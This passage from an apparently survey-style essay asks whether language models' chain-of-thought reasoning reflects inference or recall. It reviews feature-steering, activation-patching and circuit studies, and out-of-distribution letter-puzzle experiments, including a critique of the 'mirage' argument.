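| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
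| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% |

The boost produced 71 to 102 percent of the gain from the step-by-step instruction. Boosting random features in LLaMA-3.1-8B gave an average accuracy of only 26.1 percent, so the gain depended on the choice of feature.

In one example, LLaMA-3.1-8B's most probable first tokens looked like answers, such as "$" and "16", but boosting the single feature made "Let" the most probable. This resembles Wang and Zhou's method of picking a different first token. Boosting the feature even slightly later had far less effect, probably because the model had already begun to give an answer.

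The feature seems to indicate that the model is working in steps, whether or not the steps are right. It was more active with the step-by-step instruction than with the direct one, but its activity did not predict which answers were correct. Stock phrases alone did not explain its activity either. When He and colleagues asked the model to restate the problem using words like "First" and "Next" but without reasoning, the feature was less active than when the model answered directly.

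They also tried the reverse intervention on Qwen3-4B, suppressing 25 of these features while the model followed the step-by-step instruction. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1 to 12.1 percent, and on a logical deduction task from 98.8 to 62.8 percent. The responses stayed about as long as before, so length alone did not make them accurate.

However, these scores are well below the same model's scores when it answered directly (34.5 and 83.2 percent). If suppression had only removed the trigger, accuracy should have fallen to about that level. Either the features also contribute to the reasoning, or suppressing so many of them at every token disrupted something else. Suppressing 25 random features instead would help distinguish between these explanations.

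The boost gave no consistent gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and the step-by-step instruction lowered the accuracy of all six models. He and colleagues attribute this to GPQA depending less on multi-step reasoning, but a length limit may be the real cause. With the instruction, the Qwen3 responses averaged about 510 tokens and varied very little in length, which suggests that the program cut many of them off before they reached an answer. When He and colleagues tested a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, its step-by-step responses averaged over 3,500 tokens. That model's accuracy on GPQA rose from 34.3 percent to 42.9 percent with the instruction and to 41.4 percent with the boost.

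These comparisons all use instructions, but Cheng and colleagues found that exemplars added little for strong models that already had an instruction. We would expect this if instructions and exemplars trigger the same ability. A more direct test would check whether the Leah exemplar activates the same feature, and whether suppressing that feature removes the exemplar's benefit.

### What base models can already do

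If training on text gives a model the ability to reason, that ability should be present in base models, which have had no further training. Reasoning models are usually base models trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Several studies have examined whether this further training adds new skills or only makes the model use skills it already has.

Very little training can sometimes improve a model's accuracy substantially. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single problem raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 MATH problems from 36.0 to 72.8 percent. Training on a larger set of problems, but rewarding only the format of the answer, raised it from the same baseline to 65.0 percent. One problem can hardly teach a model mathematics, and a format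 reward contains no information about which solutions are right.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make a base model behave like a reasoning model without retraining it. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its activations. The base model then wrote the solution, while the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add and when.

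On average, the vectors closed about 76 percent of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model when the reasoning model had been trained only with reinforcement learning, but just 11 percent when it had been trained on a stronger model's solutions. Qwen2.5-32B was the base for reasoning models of both kinds. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 69 percent to 95.5 percent with vectors for the reinforcement learning model, but only to 78.4 percent with vectors for the model trained on solutions, although both reasoning models scored above 97 percent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitating a stronger model also gives it new ones. They acknowledge that the lower figure could instead reflect a weakness in how they found the vectors.

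But knowing when to check a result is arguably part of the ability to reason, and here it came from the reasoning model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, show how much this can matter on hard problems. On 120 AIME problems, a Qwen3-4B base model scored 10.0 percent and a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 19.3 percent. The trained version typically began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with the same word raised its accuracy to 13.2 percent, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning.

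Using the trained model's token wherever the two models preferred different ones recovered 90.5 percent of the gain, although this affected only about 4 percent of tokens. Simple rules could not replace those choices. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when a rule inserted "Wait" into the base model's solutions at fixed kinds of places, accuracy fell to 4.5 percent. A single trigger may therefore be enough for grade-school problems, while harder ones need good decisions throughout the solution. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved as many problems as the trained one (about 61 percent), so it could often produce a correct solution but rarely did so on the first attempt.

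It is also somewhat unclear what it means for a skill to be present. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) took a vector associated with backtracking, meaning abandoning a line of reasoning and trying another, from a base model's activations. Adding the vector made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model it came from. The base model contained a related representation but did not use it to backtrack, so finding a representation in a network does not show that it has the skill.

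### Exemplars that make a model use what it has inferred

Most of this evidence comes from triggers other than exemplars. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested exemplars directly in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. Their model read a list of fruits produced by a random walk over a hidden grid, where each position had its own fruit. A few pairs of fruits then showed the task, which was to name the fruit two positions to the right of a given one.

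Each exemplar was a complete problem of this kind with the fruits in different positions, so its answer revealed nothing about the new grid. Exemplars still raised the accuracy of all three Qwen3 models on every type of grid in the main experiment.

Matsutani and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict which fruits were neighbours from the model's activations. The classifier worked about equally well with and without exemplars, so the exemplars had not given the model a better map of the grid. But when the researchers erased the map from the activations, the model's accuracy fell more in prompts with exemplars. The exemplars had apparently led the model to use a map it would have built anyway.

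This is good evidence for elicitation, but it does not rule out teaching. The classifier tested only the map, while the exemplars also showed how a complete problem works, so the model may have learned from them how to get from the map to the answer.

### Tasks that training did not cover

If exemplars only trigger existing abilities, they should fail when the model lacks the ability. *To Think or Not to Think* (Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi et al., 2025; published at ACL 2026) reports such a failure. Each problem starts with four words made of random letters. The solution forms three new words in turn, each from two earlier words, by cutting them up and shifting letters along the alphabet. The last word is the answer. The prompt never states the rule, so the model has to work it out from 39 exemplars.

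Eight models from the Qwen2.5 series, with up to 7 billion parameters, all scored zero, even when every exemplar showed the intermediate words. A lack of relevant training may not fully explain the failure, since language models often have trouble with single letters, and the limit of 1,000 tokens may have been too short for the two reasoning models in the group. Still, the models did not learn the task from exemplars that contained what a careful reader would need.

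Kothapalli and colleagues then trained three of the models on 1,000 prompts of this kind. The 7-billion-parameter model reached about 67 percent, the 1.5-billion one 15 percent, and the smallest 0.4 percent. The choice of words to combine varies between prompts, so the largest model must have learned that choice from the exemplars. It may have learned the letter operations in training and used the exemplars to work out how to apply them. If so, a model can take new information from exemplars, but only once it has the skills needed to use it.

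Other results also suggest that exemplars can supply information. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a test of reasoning about clock and calendar time, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose from 12.0 percent without exemplars to 36.8 with two and 41.4 with eight. The paper suggests that the exemplars did more than show the output format. They may have taught the model conventions it did not know, or reminded it of ones it already knew.

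The reasoning models in *From Harm to Help* could also benefit from exemplars if they used them differently. Each model compared the exemplar's question with the new one, wrote down which strategies might carry over, and then solved the new problem without seeing the exemplar's solution. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME from 34.0 percent without exemplars to 48.0 percent. The extra reasoning might account for part of the gain, but the method also beat other ways of using more computation on a problem. So the exemplars seem to have contained useful strategies that models fail to pick up from an ordinary prompt.

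Elicitation therefore explains well why exemplars help on familiar mathematics and why strong models no longer need them there. It explains less well why they help on unusual tasks, where exemplars may have to supply part of the method. Pan and colleagues' experiments with arbitrary labels suggest that large models can learn at least simple rules from a prompt.

### What a trigger does not reveal

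Researchers can find a trigger without knowing whether it triggers inference or recall. Suppose boosting a feature makes LLaMA-3.1-8B begin its answer to the problem about Omar's stamps with "Let". The model may then infer the steps, or it may recall how worked solutions with that opening usually continue. Either way, boosting the feature would raise accuracy on GSM8K and suppressing it would lower accuracy, so these changes can't distinguish inference from recall.

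The same is true of chain-of-thought decoding. Wang and Zhou found that correct chains were easier to obtain for tasks that are common in training data. This is consistent with recall, but training on many problems of one kind might also make a model better at inference on them.

The fruit grid results are harder to explain by recall alone, because the arrangement is random and appears only in the prompt. But the answer is a single word, so the experiment does not show how a model produces a chain of thought.

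## What the network computes while it writes the steps

Researchers have examined a model's activations to find out whether it infers its steps or recalls them from training. They mostly test it on short logical puzzles about letters, invented words or random words. A model can't have memorised facts about these, so it has to use the facts in the prompt.

### Patching, ablation and probes

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Suppose Omar has 18 stamps in one prompt and 14 in the other, and the correct answers are 25 and 21. If copying one attention head's output from the second run into the first changes the answer from 25 to 21, the head's output carries information about how many stamps Omar has.

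Patching can only locate computation that differs between the prompts. Both of these prompts call for an addition and then a subtraction, so the test can't locate what led the model to add. The copied state may also fit badly with the rest of the run, in which case the output may change simply because the network is disturbed.

Ablation tests a component by removing it, as Yin and Steinhardt did with attention heads. If performance drops, the model probably relied on the component, although removing it may also have disrupted something else. If performance holds up, the component may still have contributed, because other parts of a large network often compensate for the loss.

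The classifier that Matsutani and colleagues trained to predict neighbouring fruits from activations is a probe. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information it predicts, but the network may not use that information. A powerful probe may even compute it from simpler information in the activations.

Researchers combine these methods to search for circuits. In their survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat a circuit as a part of the network's computation, such as a set of heads and the connections between them. A circuit is necessary for a task if the model fails without it, and sufficient if the model still succeeds when researchers ablate the other heads.

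### Deductions about invented categories

In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) generated questions from small artificial worlds described in formal logic, so that a program could parse a model's chain of thought into a formal proof and check each step. GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, could mostly make valid individual deductions, even about invented categories. They were weaker at planning a proof. When several valid steps were available, they did not explore the options systematically. For example, if Max is both a lempus and a lorpus, a proof can validly start from either fact, but perhaps only the first leads to the answer.

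The valid steps are evidence of inference, since no training text defines "lempus." The planning weakness may not apply to current models, which are far more capable than those of 2022.

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) used questions from this test to study Llama-2-7B in *How to think step-by-step*. Their prompts contained exemplars with rationales, followed by a new question. One question gives the facts that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and asks whether Max is bright. The model writes five sentences:

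| Sentence | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Max is a lempus. | Choose a fact to start from and copy it |
| Lempuses are tumpuses. | Find the fact about lempuses and copy it |
| Max is a tumpus. | Combine the two facts |
| Tumpuses are bright. | Find the fact about tumpuses and copy it |
| Max is bright. | Combine the last two facts |

Dutta and colleagues found that the groups of heads for choosing, copying and combining overlapped heavily, though they had expected separate groups. The heads they had selected for combining facts could handle all three jobs. Depending on the word being predicted, they could remove between 475 and 663 of the model's 1,024 heads and keep about 90 percent or more of its accuracy. Removing heads did the most damage when the model chose a starting fact and when it stated the first new conclusion, "Max is a tumpus". The damage at the starting fact fits Saparov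 and He's finding that choosing a step is harder for models than making one.

In the first half of the network, attention heads move information between related categories. To show this, Dutta and colleagues trained probes to tell whether, according to the prompt, one thing was another, was not, or had no stated relation to it. The probes worked on invented names they had not seen in training, and their accuracy peaked between layers 10 and 15. Simple linear probes failed, so the more complex ones may have computed some of these relations themselves. Peak accuracy was about the same with no exemplars as with four. Llama-2 apparently links the facts in a question without needing exemplars, as the elicitation account predicts.

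The heads that write the next word appear only from about layer 16, halfway through the network. Around the same depth, heads begin to favour pairs of adjacent words from the prompt over pairs common in training. Several heads usually write the same word at once.

Dutta and colleagues traced the attention backwards through the layers to find where these heads get the word. When the model copied a fact, the word came mainly from the question. When it drew a conclusion, some heads also took the word from steps it had already written. Other heads took it from the exemplars, which could lead to errors because the same invented name might play a different role there. These routes from the exemplars were mostly in the first half of the network and became rarer as the chain progressed.

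Llama-2 drew both on the steps it had written and directly on the question. Tracing attention shows where a word could have come from, but not how much the answer depends on each source.

### Why writing steps adds computing power

Any result that a model writes down, such as the total of 74 in Leah's problem, becomes input for its later runs. This adds computing power because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before it produces a token.

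Formal results support this. Dutta and colleagues describe a proof by Feng and others (2023) that a transformer can't answer certain arithmetic problems directly unless its size grows extremely fast with problem length. A transformer of fixed depth can solve them if it writes intermediate steps. The proof covers only what such networks could compute, so it doesn't show that training teaches them to do it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes models that solved complex tasks while writing only dots. Extra tokens can therefore help even without content, though a row of dots did not help the ordinary models in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

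### Transplanting the effect of a chain of thought

Most patching experiments change one position in the text, but a chain of thought extends over many tokens. In August 2026, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir tried to address this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, 32 arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP test set. Each prompt contained one exemplar, with either a rationale or only an answer, and the exemplar always introduced the final number with "The answer is".

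They recorded each head's output at every token of the chain of thought. They then inserted these outputs, one at a time, into the run without a chain, just before the model gave its answer. No single head made a meaningful difference. They therefore grouped the tokens by part of speech, selected the three most influential heads for each group, and inserted all the selected heads' outputs together.

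This brought the model's next-token predictions closer to those it made after a full chain of thought. The average distance between the two fell from 0.39 to 0.24, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (the maximum difference). On a few problems, the distance remained above 0.6. Inserting random numbers did not have this effect, so disturbance alone didn't cause the improvement.

The inserted states might have contained the finished answer, since a chain of thought usually states the result before it ends. To check whether the states carried only details of the problem, Dura and colleagues took them from a chain about a different problem. The effect weakened but did not disappear, so something in the states was reusable. That could have been a general tendency to produce a number rather than a method for finding the right one.

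They also removed the selected heads and counted how many of the 32 problems the model still got right.

| Heads removed | With a chain of thought | Direct answer | Bare equation, such as 14 + 312 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Heads selected by patching | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Heads selected using random numbers | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Random heads | 12 | 5 | 11 |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones. But removing heads selected using random numbers was almost as harmful: it left four right answers with a chain of thought, while removing the original selection left none. Some heads may simply be important for almost everything the model does. After the removals, the model sometimes lost the phrase that introduces the answer, mixed in material from the exemplar, or garbled numbers, so Dura and colleagues describe the heads as a "reasoning-support" circuit rather than one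 that only reasons. The results are good evidence that chain-of-thought prompting changes the computation behind the answer, but they don't show whether that computation is inference.

### From premises to conclusion in a syllogism

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced a smaller problem in more detail. They gave GPT-2 Medium the premises "All A are B" and "All B are C" and had it complete the sentence "Therefore, all A are". The right completion is C, and they measured how strongly the model preferred C to B. For comparison, they changed the second premise to "All D are C", which breaks the link between the premises and makes B the right completion.

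By patching activations between such prompts, they could follow the inference through the network's layers:

1. In layers 5 to 7, induction heads match the B in the second premise with the B in the first.
2. In layers 9 to 12, other heads continue "all A are" in the way the first premise did. This pushes the model towards B, the wrong answer.
3. In layer 11, a head at the position of C reads information from the second B and writes a signal that makes B less likely.
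4. From about layer 14, further heads carry information from C's position to the end of the text, and C overtakes B.

The network thus begins to repeat the first premise and then corrects itself. When the terms were letters, the circuit was necessary and sufficient. It also worked when Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers or "All … are" with "Each … is". A version of GPT-2 Medium trained further on argumentative texts used nearly the same circuit, which suggests that the circuit came from the original training.

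The model finds C largely by ruling out the term that occurs in both premises, which is a general procedure but not the textbook rule. The same procedure might favour C after "All A are B. All C are B", although nothing then follows about A and C. Kim and colleagues tested only valid syllogisms, in 15 forms, so we can't tell from their results whether the circuit can distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. Even on these valid forms, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy ranged from 4 to 84 percent.

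Content also affected how the model processed syllogisms. Kim and colleagues tested syllogisms written with real words, some with true premises ("All men are humans") and some with false ones ("All people are blond"). Removing the circuit reduced performance on both kinds, but the circuit alone could restore performance only when the premises were true. With false premises, the model also depended on other heads, which probably carry knowledge about the world.

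A further test changed the subject of the syllogism, such as "men". This should not affect whether the model prefers the right ending over the repeated term. With letters, the change made no difference on average, but with real words it considerably weakened the preference for the right ending. GPT-2's inference was therefore fairly abstract when the terms were meaningless letters, but mixed with familiar associations when they were real words.

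Some later small models were less affected by what the premises said.

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | 31% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |

The Llama and Pythia models used a similar circuit, while the Qwen models suppressed the repeated term at the end of the text. Even the best model was still less accurate when the premises were false.

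### Finding the rule and the relevant facts

A syllogism of this kind has no irrelevant premises, so the model doesn't have to choose which to use. *A Implies B* (2024) studied problems that require this choice. In one, the rules are that A or B implies C and that D implies E. The facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true, and the question is whether C is true. Each prompt also contained four or six exemplars with short proofs. A correct proof begins with "A", so the model has to find the right rule and the right fact before it writes its first word.

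The study compared runs that asked about C with runs that asked about E, and patched activations between them. In Gemma-2-9B, this identified four groups of heads, which work roughly in order:

- The first group uses the question to find the rule that ends in C. One of these heads gives that C over 85 percent of its attention.
- The second group moves information about the rule to the position where the answer will begin.
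- The third group attends to the facts that the rule needs.
- The last group picks out the fact that the proof should start with.

To check the role of the first group, the researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which moved the relevant rule without changing the right answer. As expected, patching in the old location had the largest effect on the heads that locate the rule.

The four groups contain only 13 heads. When the researchers fixed all the other heads to the values they had when the question was about E, the 13 heads still produced 94 percent of the model's normal preference for the right word. When they also fixed any one of the four groups, most or all of that preference disappeared. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B had similar groups, and Gemma-2-27B also had heads that respond to whether a rule contains "and" or "or".

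This is closer to what we ordinarily call inference, because the network selects a rule, checks its conditions and acts on the result. It is also hard to explain as recall of a particular sequence, since the path through the network changes with the question and the position of the rule. But the analysis covers mainly the first word of a proof, and it used only letters, so it can't show whether familiar content would interfere. The models were also only 70 to 86 percent accurate. When they failed on an "or" rule, they always chose the wrong fact at the start, a selection error somewhat like those Saparov and He found in GPT-3.

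*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar organisation in Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral models, which process problems in successive phases and have specialised heads. It also used short problems of one or two deductions and examined only successful reasoning.

### Rules that apply to arbitrary words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task in which the exemplars supply the rule. Each exemplar has three words, and the third repeats the first or the second. After "cup tree cup" and "lamp river lamp", for example, the model should complete "stone glass" with "stone". Llama3-70B did this correctly 95 percent of the time, although the words were random and had no associations that could help it.

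The network first represents each word by its role, such as "the word that comes back". Attention heads in the middle layers then use the exemplars to predict which role comes next, and later heads retrieve the word with that role in the new case. In programming terms, the network predicts a variable, A or B, and then looks up its current value.

A patching experiment separated the roles from the words themselves. "Cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup" end in the same word, but it repeats the first word in one case and the second word in the other. Copying the output of certain early heads at this position should therefore switch the word's role without changing the word. As expected, this pushed the model from "stone" towards "glass". When the researchers removed the most important heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing less important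 heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost all heads were gone.

The middle heads were largely the same as function-vector heads and mostly distinct from induction heads. This helps explain what a function vector contains, at least in this task. The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the heads also retained some information about the particular words. Yang, Campbell and colleagues suggest that this may be why familiar content affects models' reasoning, as it did in GPT-2's syllogisms.

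Whether a network develops such a mechanism seems to depend on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a similar task. In some training sets, each word always had the same role, so a network could succeed by memorising roles instead of comparing words. To see which method a network used, they replaced the internal representation of one role with that of the other and measured the flip rate, or how often the network switched to the other rule's answer.

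Networks trained on words with no fixed role had a flip rate of 98 percent, while those trained on words with fixed roles had a rate close to zero. Both were nearly perfect on problems like those in training. More varied data also favoured the abstract mechanism. With 100 words, the flip rate was 5 percent for two rules and 95 percent for ten. Some networks that began with a simpler method developed the abstract one after much longer training.

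Li and Webb then reversed the words' usual roles in the test problems. Networks with a 100-word vocabulary failed if every word had kept a fixed role in training. Networks with larger vocabularies still succeeded, so a low flip rate apparently doesn't always mean a network depends on memorised roles. The main result still matters to the dispute about language models, because two networks can be equally accurate on familiar problems and solve them by different methods.

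### Copying as a part of inference

These circuits do much of their work by copying words from earlier in the text. When Llama-2 writes "Max is a tumpus", it copies the last word from a sentence about lempuses. That doesn't make the step an imitation, because the question doesn't include the statement that Max is a tumpus. The model has to use one fact to choose which word to copy from another fact, and it can do this with names it has never seen. A person writing out a logical proof also copies symbols from line to line, and makes the inference by choosing them according to a rule.

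If inference means deriving a step by a rule that also works on new content, then Llama3-70B makes inferences in the word task, and so does Llama-2 when it reasons about invented categories. The syllogism circuit meets this definition with letters but only partly with real words. The models presumably learned these procedures from many texts with the same form, which involves some imitation. But applying such a procedure to new facts is still inference, because a procedure learned from examples can still be a rule.

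It's less clear how often models reason this way. The circuit studies used problems that need only a few operations, and several analysed only the cases the model got right. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that tracing circuits is still labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. None of these studies traced a complete solution to a word problem like the one about Omar's stamps. Dura and colleagues came closest, but they did not separate choosing the operations from doing the arithmetic.

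Arithmetic may also work differently from logic. *Opening the Black Box* describes evidence that models calculate with a "bag of heuristics", many simple pattern detectors instead of one procedure. The survey also describes shortcuts from question to answer that operate alongside the step-by-step work, as Dutta and colleagues found in Llama-2. A model that can infer the steps for invented categories may therefore still rely on recall when a word problem looks familiar.

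## Problems unlike the training data

Researchers can also look for inference without examining the network, by giving a model problems unlike those in its training data. Suppose the problem about Omar's stamps adds the odd rule that the two digits of the total swap places when the brothers pool their 45 stamps. A model that applies the rule writes 54 and then 54 − 20 = 34, while one that recalls the usual steps for such problems gets 25.

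This test works only if the problem is new to the model, since the model may otherwise recall the right answer. The model must also have enough information, from its training or the prompt, to solve the problem. Otherwise, a wrong answer is not evidence of how the model reasons. Novelty is hard to establish for commercial models because their developers rarely publish the training data. Some researchers therefore train their own models on artificial tasks, while others choose tasks whose frequency in ordinary text they can estimate.

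### The constrained-imitation position

Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, argue that a chain of thought imitates the form of reasoning. On their account, an instruction to think step by step works as a constraint on the model's output. It makes the model more likely to reproduce the kind of worked explanation that was common in its training data. The probability of an answer then depends on the steps already written:

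P(answer | question, instruction, step 1, …, step k).

Steps like those in the exemplars often come before correct answers in the training data, so imitating them raises accuracy. The model doesn't need to represent why one step follows from another. For instance, it can add three-digit numbers by imitating the carrying it has seen many times.

Shao and Cheng contrast this with "true reasoning", for which they give five criteria:

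- combining known concepts and rules in new ways
- manipulating abstract variables, whatever their surface form
- understanding cause and effect, including what would have happened otherwise
- staying logically consistent, and correcting inconsistencies even in new contexts
- applying principles to problems whose structure differs from those in training

Understanding causes is a much higher standard than inference requires. A model could infer how many chocolates Leah and her sister have left without any such understanding.

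The paper is an argument and reports no experiments. One of its tables rates language models below true reasoners on handling new problems and abstract symbols, but Shao and Cheng label the comparison hypothetical. They predict that a model would probably fail at arithmetic in a radically different system of symbols, because it can't derive the system's rules from first principles. But nobody can derive the meaning of unknown numerals that way, so the test is fair only if the prompt explains the symbols. It is then less obvious that a model would fail. Llama3-70B, for example, could apply a simple rule to random words when the exemplars demonstrated it.

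Shao and Cheng also consider their account the simpler one, since it explains both the successes and the failures of written reasoning. That flexibility makes the account hard to test. If a model solves a new problem, we can always suppose that the training data included something similar, unless we know what it contained.

### Letter puzzles with a known training set

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, solved this problem by training transformers from scratch on strings of letters. They used two operations. Rotating moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so A becomes N and N becomes A. Shifting moves the first letter of the string to the end. Each problem gives a string and codes for two operations, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer. For APPL, rotating and then shifting gives

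APPL → NCCY → CCYN.

Zhao and colleagues then varied how much the test problems differed from the training problems. They counted a solution as correct only if every part of it matched.

| Test problems | Example of training | Example of test | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar combination | Rotate, shift | Rotate, shift | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | Rotate, shift; shift, rotate; shift, shift | Rotate, rotate | 0.01% |
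| One operation unseen | Rotate, rotate | Rotate, shift | 0% |
| Both operations unseen | Shift, shift | Rotate, rotate | 0% |

With new combinations, the models got the intermediate string right every time but almost never got the answer right. One model, trained only to rotate and then shift, had to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then shifted instead of rotating and answered HFCU. The right answer is HUSP, because a second rotation undoes the first. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models followed the most similar sequence from their training, as expected if they were relying on recall.

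Even the 0.01 percent seems to be a coincidence. Rotating ANAN gives the same result as shifting it, so a model that picks the wrong operation still gets the right answer. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 26 have this property, or 0.006 percent, which rounds to the reported figure. When Zhao and colleagues excluded them, no correct answers remained.

A model that had learned to rotate and then shift also faced problems that asked for the reverse order. All of its answers were right, and all of its intermediate strings were wrong. This is possible because the two operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result:

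APPL → PPLA → CCYN.

The model wrote NCCY as its intermediate step, as it had in training, but still reached the correct answer, CCYN. Anyone who checked only the answers would have thought it had generalised perfectly.

A little further training removed the failures, even when problems with the new combination made up just 0.00015 of the data. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly enlarges the range of familiar problems without giving the model an abstract ability. The result can also be read as evidence of generalisation. If the training set had contained every four-letter string once, 0.00015 of it would have been about 69 examples, and a model that only memorised those could not have solved the remaining problems. The models apparently already had most of what they needed, but lacked evidence about what the new pair of codes meant.

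### Changes of letters, length and format

Other tests kept the operations and changed the strings. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to zero when the strings had familiar letters in a new order or contained new letters. A model trained on the letters A to M had to shift NNNQ, which only requires moving the first N to the end. It wrote AACE instead of NNQN, using letters from its training. The models also failed when strings were shorter or longer than the four-letter strings used in training. They tended to add or drop letters to keep the usual length. For example, a model gave a four-letter answer for a five-letter string.

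The number of steps mattered in the same way. Models did well on problems with the same number of steps as those in their training and failed on problems with a different number. In one case, a model that had learned to rotate twice was asked to rotate AABD once. It wrote a long, partly random intermediate string and then answered AABD instead of NNOQ.

Zhao and colleagues tested format by inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the problem. Accuracy fell steadily as the changes became more frequent. Insertions reduced accuracy the most, and changes to the letters or the operation codes reduced it more than changes elsewhere.

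The results were similar for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and for two transformer designs. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter puzzles.

| Test after further training on two-step problems | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combination | 100% | 100% |
| New combination | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Unseen operation | 0% | 0% |
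| One step | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5 percent of the problem altered | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 30 percent altered | 1.09% | 0.22% |

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution and comes from memorised or interpolated patterns instead of logical inference.

### Does the evidence support the "mirage"?

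Zhao and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem as well as experiments. With high probability,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here B is the largest possible error on one problem, Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems on a scale from 0 to 1, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The theorem guarantees a low error when Δ is small, but it doesn't show that the error must be high when Δ is large, because it only limits the error from above. If the test contains no problem that could have appeared in training, then Δ = 1 and the theorem limits the error to about 2B. This is twice the largest possible error, so every model satisfies the bound, including one that solves every new problem.

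Another theorem in the paper does put an upper limit on success. But its proof comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it assumes that every unfamiliar letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by some factor below one.

Several of the experiments also include problems that no reasoner could solve. A model trained only on rotating strings can't know what the code for shifting means, because the problems don't explain it. It also can't work out how to rotate letters that never appeared in the training problems, because it has only arbitrary symbols and no alphabet to consult. The zero scores on unseen operations are therefore not evidence for or against inference. Shifting new letters is a fairer test, since a general rule for moving the first symbol to the end would work on any letters, and the model that wrote AACE clearly hadn't learned one.

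New combinations of familiar operations are the strongest evidence, but the training data gave the models little reason to learn the operations separately. If every training problem uses a rotation followed by a shift, the codes for the operations never vary, and a model can ignore them and still answer correctly. A model trained only on rotating twice has an even easier task, because the answer is always the original string, and it is applying that same rule when it answers AABD with AABD.

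Training on three of the four combinations also allows a shortcut. Because the operations commute, the model can answer with the rotated and shifted string whenever the code for rotating appears, and shift twice otherwise. This fits all the training problems in the table's example but gives the wrong answer for rotating twice, much as Zhao and colleagues observed. They did not test whether their models used this shortcut, but in a further experiment they made it unavailable by replacing rotation with reversal, which turns APPL into LPPA and does not commute with shifting. Models trained on three of these combinations solved 6.7 or 9.2 percent of problems with the fourth. This is better than 0.01 percent but still poor, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation.

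The narrowness of the training may explain more. More varied training helped Li and Webb's networks and the one that Wang, Chang and Wu tested on withheld combinations. Zhao and colleagues' own results also suggest this, since models handled new string lengths better when the training text came in segments of varying length. A stronger test would be to train models on dozens of operations in many combinations and withhold some. If the models still failed, the case against inference would be much more general.

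LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B already had broad training, but their further training used about three million examples in a single format (24,000 steps of 128 examples). That could easily teach a model to produce two-step solutions whatever the question. The results show that narrow training can make a capable model rigid, but not how the same model would do without this training if the prompt explained the operations in words.

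### Replies and the authors' defence

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke complains that people keep asking whether chain-of-thought reasoning is "really" reasoning, which he calls "the least interesting question possible". He would rather know how accurately the chain reflects the process behind it. His complaint about the word is reasonable, but users still need to know whether a model that does well on familiar problems will also do well on new ones.

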